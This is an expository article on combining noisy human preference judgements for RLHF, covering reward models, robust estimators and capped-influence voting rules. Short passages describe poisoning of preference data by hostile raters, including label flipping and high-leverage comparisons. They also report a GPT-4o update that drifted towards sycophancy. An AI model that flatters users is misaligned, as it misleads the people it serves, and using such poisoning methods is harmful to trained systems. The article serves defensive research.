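# Robust estimators and performance weighting for combining noisy human preference feedback

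## Preference feedback from many raters and two ways to combine it

Preference feedback is a person's judgement about which of several outputs is better, or how good a single output is. Developers of AI systems collect it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a clear summary, but most people can pick the better of two when they see both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method built on such judgements, became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF uses judgements from many people, called raters. Some are tired, some share a prejudice, some want different things from a chatbot, and a few may want to do damage. Developers therefore need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many judgements into one label, score or model update.

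One kind of rule for combining preference feedback limits how much any single contribution can affect the result. Another gives more weight to raters who have judged better in the past.

### From judgements to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main ways to collect preferences from raters. A rater can compare two answers to the same prompt, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or score a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on the comparisons. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-step comparison scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint, and then reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training. Chat products also collect cruder feedback from ordinary users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

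Human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. Many teams now use an AI model as the judge instead, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer may be wrong, since it only has to be better than the alternative. That makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a rater judged well.

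To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if 60% of raters prefer A, its score is higher by about 0.41. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

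A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that estimates r for any prompt and answer. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. They do this by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) across the comparisons. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a second language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original version.

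Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) derive direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the same formula in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones than they were in a fixed reference copy.

Neither procedure, in its standard form, has a term for who made the judgement. Every comparison gets the same weight, so pooling the data is already an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the fitted scores reflect the sampling scheme and the loss function as well as the people, and are not a neutral "human preference".

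### Federated learning

In federated learning, a technique that dates from around 2016, many devices or organisations train one shared model while each keeps its own data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) sets out a typical round. A server selects some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client computes an update from its local data, and the server combines the updates, changes the shared model and starts again. The server usually takes a weighted average of the updates, as *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes, and the standard version weights clients by how much data they hold. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that Google has used the method to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestion for its phone keyboard. They also acknowledge that verifying what clients actually computed can be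 difficult. Some systems make this harder by encrypting the updates to protect privacy, so that the server sees only their total. Such a server cannot take a median of the updates or keep a record of each client's conduct without additional mechanisms.

The same arrangement works for preference feedback. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated each country in a set of international opinion surveys as one client. The server sends out the language model's answers, and each country's local reward model scores them and returns only the scores. *APPA* (2026) uses a similar design. Combining these scores is the same problem a developer has with many raters, except that each score represents a whole population. "Contributor" here means anything that the aggregation treats as one unit, whether a rater,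 an account or a federated client.

### Five sources of bad input

Random error is the mildest problem. A rater misreads a sentence or wavers between two answers of nearly equal quality, but these mistakes go in both directions, so they cancel out with enough raters.

Careless raters, by contrast, have stopped doing the task. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Researchers have written a lot about paid online workers who "game" their tasks, but the interviewees more often blamed fatigue, or shortcuts such as judging the tone of a text by its keywords. Careless raters who in effect toss a coin weaken a majority without reversing it. If a third of all raters do so, 60% support for A among the rest shrinks to about 57% overall.

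*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme and compared this with a random baseline. It found that most annotators were more consistent than the baseline, but that inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate group of "bad" annotators. Any cut-off for excluding people is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

Consistent bias does not cancel, because many raters lean the same way. Lambert lists a taste for long answers, a taste for particular formatting, and sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with what they already believe. Adding raters only makes the biased result look more certain. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks,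 and that this and other changes may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It also says that the changes together weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025), which could happen without any user being careless or malicious.

Raters can sincerely disagree, as when one wants a blunt answer and another a gentle one, but an aggregation rule that assumes agreement wrongly treats the difference as error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that is noise, caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that is signal, which arises because the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The second kind is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples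 contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

The last source is hostile raters, who submit false judgements to change the result and may coordinate with each other. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes attackers who reverse the labels on existing comparisons or add new comparisons, and shows that both RLHF and DPO are vulnerable to such attacks. The line between hostile and sincere raters is not always clear, because a rater with a genuine preference may have reason to exaggerate it when groups want different things.

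These causes are hard to tell apart. Asking the same rater the same question again after some time helps a little. Raters who made a random error or chose at random may change their answers, while bias, conviction and a steady attack all produce the same answer again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a test. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) instead recorded how annotators read and re-read the answers before choosing, which may help show whether a disagreement comes from opinion, low confidence or poor work.

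The fault may also lie outside the rater. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguous instructions from items that do not contain enough information to settle the question. They report that annotation managers often treat low agreement as error anyway, and respond by rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay them. This punishes annotators for a badly written question without fixing the question.

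### Equal limits or earned influence

Robust estimators, such as the median, are aggregation rules whose result stays close to the right one when a minority of the inputs is arbitrary. They don't require an estimate of each rater's reliability. An extreme value has little effect whether it was deliberate or accidental. A new rater counts as much as an experienced one, but an excellent rater also counts no more than a mediocre one.

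Performance weighting sets each contributor's influence according to a quality estimate computed from that contributor's record. The record may consist of responses to gold questions, whose answers the organiser already knows, or of agreement with other raters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that ordinary training gives a comparison on which five raters split three to two the same weight as a unanimous one. Their method estimates each rater's reliability together with the most likely true preference, then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

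Some weights that depend on history fall outside this category. The adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues is based on how well the language model has served each group in the past, and it gives more influence to groups that the model has served badly. This is a correction for fairness and does not depend on whether a group's scores were good.

Robust estimators limit every rater's influence equally, while performance weighting gives more influence to raters with a good record. Raters do differ, and ignoring their records discards information, but a record can be wrong, and someone can deliberately build up a good one. Tasks with no right answer pose a further problem. *NUTMEG* (2025) observes that methods for estimating annotators' competence assume that disagreement indicates error, so they can make a sincere minority look incompetent. Robust estimators do not specially protect that minority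 either, because views far from the rest have little effect on a median.

### Ten raters, and why the form of the input matters

For example, ten raters might score how much better answer A is than answer B, with negative scores meaning that B is better.

| Raters | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Eight honest | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Two hostile | −10, −10 | −10 |
| All ten | | −1.2 |

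The honest raters agree closely that A is better, by about one point. By the plain mean of all ten scores, however, B is better, and by a larger margin. Contamination, the share of inputs that do not come from the honest population, is only 20% here. Removing one of the two hostile raters still leaves B ahead, with a mean of about −0.2. If the scale has no limits, a single rater can move the mean to any value.

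If the same ten people vote for A or B instead, A wins eight to two, and the hostile raters cannot make their votes count for more. Coding a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0 makes the median the majority choice. A robust estimator adds little here because voting has already removed the extreme values.

Enough hostile raters can still flip a majority vote. Suppose 100 honest raters split 60 to 40 for A, and every hostile rater votes for B. Twenty hostile raters produce a tie and one more flips the result, so the threshold is 20 out of 120, or one sixth of all raters. In general, if a share p of honest raters prefers A, the majority flips once the hostile share of all raters exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold falls as honest raters become more evenly split, from 44% when 90% of them prefer A to 9% when 55% do.

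Hostile raters can degrade a reward model well before they flip the majority, because the Bradley–Terry fit uses the proportion of votes as well as the winner. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer A, and 10% of all raters are hostile and vote against it. A's share of the vote falls from 60% to 54%, and the fitted gap between the two scores drops from 0.41 to 0.16. A still wins, but the training signal in its favour is less than half as strong.

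The feedback format determines how extreme an input can be. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) asked crowd workers to rate ten popular paintings by choosing between pairs, by giving one to five stars, and by assigning any positive whole number. One rater out of ten can shift the mean star rating by at most 0.4, but there is no limit on the shift when raters can choose any positive whole number. The format also affects how extreme honest raters' scores are. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites survey research from 2000 in which forced rankings produced fewer extreme scores than rating scales did.

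Federated learning updates are even more exposed. Each update can contain millions of numbers, and unless the server imposes a limit, a client can make any of them arbitrarily large. A plain voting system has the same weakness if it doesn't limit how many votes each contributor can cast. In the 60-to-40 example, one account that submits 21 votes for B has the same effect as 21 hostile raters, even though each vote looks ordinary.

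## Statistical theory of the median, the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator

Most of the theory of robust estimators rests on a model that Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, proposed in 1964. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, writes it as

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

where F₀ is the distribution of honest scores, H can be any distribution at all, and ε is the contamination. In the ten-rater example ε is 20% and H puts everything at −10. The task is to find the centre of F₀ without knowing H. The model offers no help against a bias that honest raters share, because that bias is part of F₀.

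### Three estimators on the same ten scores

The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle ones when the number of scores is even. For the ten raters it is (0.9 + 1.0)/2 = 0.95. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the scores at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the two highest and two lowest leaves 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.92.

Huber's estimator starts from the fact that the ordinary mean is the value T with the smallest sum of squared distances (x − T)². Squaring gives distant scores their power. Huber kept the square for scores within a threshold k of T and let the penalty grow only in a straight line beyond it. The best T then solves

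ψ(x₁ − T) + ψ(x₂ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

where ψ(r) equals r when r lies between −k and k, and stops at −k or k outside that range. Each term is the pull of one score on the estimate. With k = 1, the eight honest scores, which add up to 8.0, all lie within the threshold, and each hostile score pulls with a force of exactly −1:

(8.0 − 8T) − 1 − 1 = 0, so T = 0.75

All three rules put A ahead, whereas the plain mean gave −1.2. Huber's estimator equals the mean when k is very large and approaches the median as k shrinks towards zero.

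### How many bad scores each rule survives

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push an estimator's result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971, and its finite-sample version to the early 1980s. The next table shows what happens if the rater who gave 1.3 also turns hostile and submits −10.

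| Rule | Two hostile raters | Three hostile raters | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | −2.33 | 0 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Mean after dropping two at each end | 0.92 | −0.93 | 20% |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 50% |

The trimmed mean fails abruptly once there are more bad scores at one end than it drops there. If it drops the two lowest scores, a third bad score at the bottom enters the average. Its breakdown point equals the share of scores it drops at each end. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proves that Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of 50%, as does every estimator of its type in which a score's pull is bounded and never weakens with distance. No sensible estimator of a centre can do better than 50%, because once half the scores are bad, nothing in the data shows which half to believe.

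Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion, and the table supports this. If a fourth hostile rater replaces the one who gave 1.2, Huber's estimate falls to 0.25. The estimator has not broken down in the technical sense, but its estimate is only a quarter of the honest raters' margin.

The breakdown point is even less informative on a bounded scale. Nobody can push a star rating to infinity, so even the mean never breaks down by this definition. Votes are a worse case, because their median is the majority choice, and in the earlier 60-to-40 example one hostile rater in six was enough to produce a tie. Despite its 50% breakdown point, the median can fail to pick the right winner when fewer than half the raters are hostile.

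### How far one score pulls

To see what a small amount of contamination does, statisticians use the influence function, which *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Mix a tiny share t of scores at the value x into the distribution F, see how far the estimate T moves, and divide by t:

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

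Here Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x. The influence of a score x on the mean is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. Its influence on the median m is +1/(2f(m)) if x is above m and −1/(2f(m)) if x is below, where f(m) is the density of scores at the median, so scores of −10 and −10,000 have the same effect if both are below the median. For Huber's estimator, the influence is ψ(x − T) divided by the share of scores within the threshold. It rises linearly with x within the threshold and is constant beyond it.

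The trimmed mean has an influence function of the same shape as Huber's. Extreme scores still affect the trimmed mean even though it discards them, because a bad score trimmed from the bottom lets an honest low score stay in. With the two hostile raters, trimming kept 0.7 and 0.8 but dropped 1.2 and 1.3, giving 0.92 when the honest raters' mean was 1.0.

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that a bounded influence function also bounds the approximate bias from a small amount of contamination. If honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest influence is 1.25 for the median, 1.40 for a mean that drops the top and bottom 20% of scores, and 1.64 for Huber's estimator at its usual threshold of 1.345. Contamination of 1% can thus move the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations. Loh cites a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel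 and colleagues that such linear approximations are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it.

One score has bounded influence on the median, but the bound is large when the density f(m) is small. This happens when half the raters love an answer and half hate it, because few scores then lie near the middle. With 51 raters at +1 and 50 at −1, the median is +1, and one rater who switches sides moves it to −1.

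### Why Huber's estimate moved further than the median

The two hostile scores moved the median from 1.0 to 0.95 and Huber's estimate from 1.0 to 0.75, although both rules limit their pull. Under the median, every score pulls with the same force regardless of its distance from the estimate, so an honest score of 1.0 fully offsets one at −10. Huber's estimate moved further because a score inside the threshold pulls only in proportion to its distance from the estimate. The honest scores sit close together, so the estimate settles 0.25 below their mean, where eight honest pulls averaging 0.25 balance two hostile pulls of 1.

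A threshold of 1 is also high for these data. The honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so a hostile score can influence the estimate as much as an honest score five standard deviations away. With the usual threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, k would be 0.27 and the estimate would be 0.92, the same as the trimmed mean.

In practice nobody knows which scores are honest, so the organiser has to estimate the spread from all ten. The hostile scores inflate the ordinary standard deviation to 4.6, so the threshold becomes 6.2, Huber's estimate is −0.56, and B wins. A robust measure of spread avoids this. The median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their own median, is 0.2 here. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation under normal errors. The threshold is then 0.40 and Huber's estimate is 0.90.

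The common practice of deleting outliers and averaging the rest fails because of the same inflation. Loh warns that several outliers can "mask" each other. Deleting every score more than three standard deviations from the mean would remove nothing here, since −10 is only 1.9 standard deviations away.

### The cost when nobody is cheating

Robust estimators lose precision when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the best possible estimator divided by the variance of the one in use. For normal errors the best estimator is the mean. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023), in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, give the median's efficiency as 2/π, or 64%. An organiser who uses medians therefore needs about 157 raters to match the precision of a mean over 100, which is a serious added cost when raters are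 the main expense.

Huber's estimator loses much less efficiency than the median. Its asymptotic variance is the average of ψ² divided by the square of the share of scores within the threshold. With a threshold of 1.345, this is 1.05 times the variance of the mean, an efficiency of 95%. A trimmed mean is equally efficient if it drops just under 7% of scores at each end, but then it breaks down at 7% contamination. Dropping 20% at each end raises the breakdown point to 20% but lowers efficiency to about 87%. Huber's estimator avoids this trade-off because its breakdown point is one half at any threshold.

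These figures assume normal errors, and a small share of erratic raters can reverse the ranking. Suppose 5% of raters are sincere but make errors five times as spread out as everybody else's. The errors are symmetric, so they bias neither estimator. But the variance of the mean rises from 1 to 2.2, while the median's rises only from 1.57 to 1.70 (all divided by the number of raters), so the median becomes the more precise of the two.

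### Bias that more raters do not remove

Honest random errors average out as the number of raters grows. Contamination that leans to one side does not. The worst case for the median puts all the bad scores on the same side, so that the median of the mixture is no longer the median of the honest scores. If honest scores are normal with standard deviation 1, Loh shows that the shift b solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of honest scores below b. Hence

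b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

The median's worst-case bias is 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, regardless of the number of raters. For Huber's estimator at the usual threshold, it is about 0.42 at 20%. Huber proved in 1964 that no estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the estimate. Improving on the median's worst case therefore requires information about the raters beyond their scores.

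Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, show how misleading ordinary confidence intervals can be when samples are contaminated. They drew 10,000 normal samples at each of several sample sizes, replaced a share of the observations in each with the value 4.0, and computed ordinary 95% intervals around Huber's estimator with a tuning constant of 1.345. With 20% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 82% of the time for samples of 20, 45% for samples of 50, 8% for samples of 100 and never for samples of 200. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and at 200 observations they extended about 0.24 on either side of an estimate that was off by roughly 0.4. With 5% contamination, coverage fell from 92% for samples of 20 to 82% for samples of 200.

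Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the threshold that gives the shortest honest interval, one that allows for bias as well as random error. For 95% intervals, the best threshold is 1.16 with 20 observations and 5% contamination, but 0.18 with 500 observations and 20% contamination, which makes Huber's estimator close to the median. The choice between Huber's estimator and the median therefore depends partly on how many raters judge each item. Efficiency matters when there are few raters because random error dominates, but with hundreds of raters nearly all the remaining error is bias.

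### Weights that come from the present score

Huber's estimator is also a weighted mean. Dividing each score's pull by its distance r from the estimate gives a weight w = ψ(r)/r, which is 1 inside the threshold and k/|r| beyond it. The equation for T then becomes

T = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights depend on T and T depends on the weights, so iterative reweighting updates each in turn until T settles. For the ten raters with k = 1, start from the median, 0.95. The hostile scores are 10.95 away and get a weight of 1/10.95 = 0.091, while every honest score gets 1. The weighted mean is 0.7545. Recomputing the weights from that value gives a mean of 0.7501, and the next round settles on 0.75.

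Huber's rule has the same form as performance weighting, but it derives each rater's weight from the distance between their score and the other raters' scores on the current item, then discards the weights when the item is finished. Past accuracy has no effect on the weights, so a rater who has lied repeatedly still gets full weight for a score near the centre, and an expert gets almost none when they are right and the other nine raters are wrong. Raters also cannot build up influence for later items.

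Other choices of ψ give distant scores even less weight. Tukey's biweight, which Schroth and colleagues describe, gives a score the weight (1 − r²/c²)² inside a cut-off c and zero outside it. It has 95% efficiency at c = 4.685 standard deviations, and with the robust spread from above it ignores the two hostile raters and returns exactly 1.0. But its equation can have several solutions. Starting from −10, the same procedure would give all eight honest scores zero weight and stay at −10, so users of the biweight start from the median. The biweight also doesn't protect against a hostile rater who picks a less extreme score inside the cut-off.

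### From scores to comparisons

A reward model learns from choices between two answers, so the estimators above do not apply to it directly. Its loss function nevertheless has some robustness built in. Let x be the difference between the two answers' features, the numbers that describe them to the model, and let θ be the weights that turn features into a reward. Write o = +1 if the rater chose the first answer and o = −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of the choice is 1/(1 + e^(−oθ·x)), and one comparison pulls on θ with the force

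o · x / (1 + e^(oθ·x))

In the gradient of the loss, the factor multiplying x always lies between −1 and 1. A false vote for B therefore contributes a gradient no larger than x, however confidently the model predicts A. The loss grows linearly for badly wrong predictions, much as Huber's does beyond the threshold. A wrong label does limited harm when x is not unusually large.

The difference x has no such limit. Statisticians call the power of an unusual item leverage. Suppose a model has one feature, and the rater prefers the first answer in 73 of 100 honest comparisons with x = 1. The fitted θ is 0.99. Adding a single false comparison in which the second answer wins lowers θ to 0.96 if that comparison also has x = 1, to 0.53 if it has x = 10, and to 0.15 if it has x = 20. At x = 50, the false comparison cancels the preference shown by the other 100. A hostile rater who can choose the answers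 as well as the vote would therefore look for pairs with a large x. Developers can reduce leverage by limiting the length of the feature vectors, whatever they do about the labels.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

The trimmed mean has a counterpart for comparisons, which drops the comparisons to which the fitted model assigns the lowest likelihood. In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) trace the underlying heuristic for regression to Legendre. They prove error bounds for a broad family of models that includes logistic regression, the model behind Bradley–Terry. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) used that result to build a method for RLHF in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

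In their setting an attacker inspects all N comparisons and changes any εN of them. This is harsher than Huber's model, where bad inputs arrive without regard to the good ones. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves, one for learning the reward and one for learning the policy, that is, the behaviour of the trained system.
2. Given the current θ, rank the comparisons in the first half by how probable the model finds the rater's choice, and keep the most probable share 1 − ε.
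3. Refit θ by maximum likelihood on the comparisons kept, with a limit on the length of θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood improves by less than a small tolerance. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to 1/ε².
5. Use the resulting reward with a reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corrupted data, on the second half.

Alternating between the two steps may not find the best possible subset, but the proof only requires it to reach a point where no small change of θ towards the true value helps much. The proof shows that every such point is close to the true value.

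In the 60-to-40 example, with 10% of raters hostile and voting for B, A had 54 votes in 100 and the fitted gap was 0.16 instead of 0.41. Trimming the least probable 10% of votes removes ten votes for B, which leaves 54 to 36 and restores the gap to exactly 0.41. If no raters are hostile, however, the same trimming turns 60 to 40 into 60 to 30 and inflates the gap to 0.69. If the hostile raters vote for A instead, to exaggerate its lead, trimming keeps all their votes and removes ten honest ones, which makes the gap 0.90, against 0.58 without trimming. These errors occur because the rule treats improbable votes as false, and an honest minority's votes are by definition the less probable ones.

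Leverage causes a different failure. In the example with x = 50, the false comparison pulls θ to just below zero, making that comparison the most probable in the data, so trimming discards an honest vote instead. For this reason, when an attacker may also have changed the features, Awasthi and colleagues first filter out items with abnormal features, which requires knowing the features' normal pattern of variation. Mandal and colleagues also filter before trimming.

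Their error bound for the reward weights is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √(log(1/(2δε))))

Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ* the true value, C a constant, L the greatest length of a feature vector and δ the probability that the bound fails. ξ measures coverage, since the comparisons must differ in every direction of the feature space by an amount proportional to ξ. Error is nearly proportional to the contamination ε. At δ = 5%, reducing ε from 10% to 1% lowers the bound by a factor of about six. Awasthi and colleagues point out that no method can reduce the error below a level proportional to ε, so here too some bias remains however much data is collected.

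The theorem requires the reward to be a linear function of known features and the user to know ε in advance. N must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε². ξ must also be at least 5ε, which is a severe restriction when there are many features. Two feature vectors of length at most L differ by at most 2L, and spreading that difference over d directions leaves ξ no larger than 4L/d, so the contamination can be at most 0.8L/d. With L = 1 and 1,000 features, the theorem allows fewer than one bad comparison in a thousand. Longer feature vectors would relax this limit, but L also appears in the exponent of the bound, and L = 10 multiplies the bound by nearly 500 million. The proof does not establish that the method works beyond these limits, though it may well do so.

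When the comparisons cover some directions poorly, θ̂ may be far from θ* even though both fit the data about equally well. In that case, Mandal and colleagues keep all the plausible rewards and choose a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. The loss in performance grows with ε^(1/4), or with √ε under a further assumption about coverage. At 1% contamination these factors are 0.32 and 0.10, compared with 0.01 if the loss were proportional to ε.

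All of these results count contamination in comparisons, whoever submitted them. A limit on each contributor's total effect requires a different kind of guarantee.

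## Proofs that cap how far one contributor can move the result

A single vote can move the median a long way, even though the median's breakdown point is 50%. If a hostile rater is the only person to score an answer and gives it −10, the median is −10. If one honest rater has also given it 1.0, the median is −4.5. The trimmed mean and Huber's estimator also return a lone score unchanged. On a platform with more items than honest raters can cover, a hostile rater can look for items nobody else has judged.

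Heavily rated items have the same weakness when honest opinion is split almost evenly, as in the earlier case of 51 raters against 50. With 50 scores at +3 and 50 at −3, one more vote of −3 moves the median from 0 to −3. Adding more raters does not prevent this if they also split evenly.

A per-contributor cap guarantees that one contributor can move the result by at most a fixed amount, whatever they submit and however few others take part.

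### Lipschitz resilience and the regularised median

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, gave this guarantee a precise form. They call an aggregation rule L-Lipschitz resilient if

|Voteₐ(θ) − Voteₐ(θ without rater n)| ≤ L

for every item a, every rater n and every possible set of scores θ, where Voteₐ is the result for item a. Removing hostile raters one at a time shows that F of them can shift an item by at most F × L. The limit applies to each item separately, so a hostile rater who scores 1,000 items can shift every one of them by L.

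Neither the mean nor the median meets this definition for any L. Allouah and colleagues propose the quadratically regularised median instead:

QrMed(θ) = the z that minimises z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + … + |z − θₙ|

Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring of stiffness 1/L that pulls z back towards zero with force z/L. Each vote pulls z towards its own score with a force of 1, as it does under the ordinary median. If no score lies exactly at z, the forces balance when

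z/L = (number of scores above z) − (number of scores below z)

A score exactly at z can pull with any force between −1 and 1.

The cap follows from this balance. Suppose a new vote moves z up by a distance Δ. The spring then pulls back with Δ/L more force. The other votes cannot supply the extra upward force needed to balance this, because any score that z passes switches from pulling up to pulling down. The new vote must therefore supply the whole increase, and its force is at most 1, so Δ/L ≤ 1 and Δ ≤ L.

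In the ten-rater example with L = 0.1, the spring has a stiffness of 10. With only the eight honest scores, z settles at 0.7, where the spring's downward force of 7 balances the upward pull of the seven higher scores. The lowest honest score is exactly 0.7. Adding the two hostile scores of −10 moves z to 0.6, where eight scores pull up and two pull down, and the spring balances the net force of 6. The shift is 0.1, within the allowed 0.2, and it would be the same if the hostile raters had submitted −10,000.

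The honest raters' mean was 1.0, however, so the spring costs 0.3 before anybody cheats. It also limits what honest raters can achieve together, since n raters can never move z further than nL from zero. Eight raters who all gave a score of 5.0 would produce a result of 0.8. A weaker spring reduces this bias but loosens the cap:

| Scores | Median | Regularised, L = 1 | Regularised, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
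| Eight honest raters | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| The same eight and two at −10 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| One hostile rater alone at −10 | −10 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 50 at +3 and 51 at −3 | −3 | −1 | −0.1 |

The bias also shrinks as more honest raters join. With 40 of them, five for each of the eight original scores, the result at L = 0.1 is exactly 1.0. The cap therefore biases the result mainly for items with few ratings, keeping it close to zero until enough people have voted.

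The cap also helps protect privacy, because if one person's scores can barely change the result, the result reveals little about that person. Allouah and colleagues show that adding random noise in proportion to L gives differential privacy, a formal limit on what anyone can infer about an individual from published results.

### Putting raters with different scales on one scale

All of this assumes that a score of 1.0 means the same thing from every rater, but some people use only the top of a scale and others use all of it. A common remedy is to stretch each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, but this fails when raters have judged different items.

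An example from Allouah and colleagues has four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score only items 1 to 3, as −3, −2 and 0. The other half score only items 2 to 4, as 0, 4 and 6. The raters agree on the true values and differ only in the scale they use. Stretching each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group, and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. Averaging the scores for each item gives 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1. The gap between the middle items is four times as large as the gaps on either side, when it should be twice as large.

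Their algorithm, Mehestan, corrects this by comparing raters with each other:

1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For every pair of raters, find the pairs of items that both scored and compare how far apart each rater put them. The ratio is one rater's vote on how much the other's scale should stretch. Combine these votes into one stretching factor per rater.
3. Compare how high each pair of raters scored the items they share, and combine the differences into one upward or downward shift per rater.
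4. Apply the factors and shifts, then take the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each item.

In the example, both groups place items 2 and 3 two thirds apart, so their scores need no further stretching. The first group scores both items 1/3 higher than the second. With enough raters, the first group's scores shift down by 1/6 and the second's shift up by 1/6. The groups then agree on both shared items, and the four results are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, with gaps in the correct proportions.

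A hostile rater could do more damage by distorting other people's scales in steps 2 and 3 than by casting a false vote, so Mehestan caps influence there too. It clips each vote on a factor or shift to within a certain distance of a regularised median, then averages the clipped votes. The permitted distance grows with the number of votes, so with enough raters the clipping has no effect and the result is the plain mean. Every stage uses a cap of L/7, which keeps a rater's total effect on each item within L.

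The accompanying guarantee of accuracy is sparse unanimity. Suppose that all raters agree apart from their scales, that any two of them have scored at least two items in common and both told those items apart, and that each item has more than N₀ scores. Mehestan then recovers the true values, up to a choice of scale, with

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true values / smallest non-zero gap)²

For the four items above and L = 0.1, N₀ is 80 × 16 = 1,280 scores per item. Halving L doubles it.

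This guarantee is weak. It doesn't cover honest raters who disagree or make mistakes, and on a large platform most pairs of raters will have no items in common. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can guarantee to recover preferences that only a majority shares. Their simulations, with 150 raters and 300 items, were more encouraging. They measured accuracy by how closely the results correlated with the true values. With L = 0.1, the cap reduced accuracy only slightly when all raters were honest. They then added hostile raters who scored every item, while each honest rater scored about 8% of them. Mehestan did much better with the cap, because without it the hostile raters could corrupt the common scale. When ratings were very sparse, though, simple stretching followed by a median did better than Mehestan, which had too few shared items to compare.

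### Why a capped rule cannot be exact

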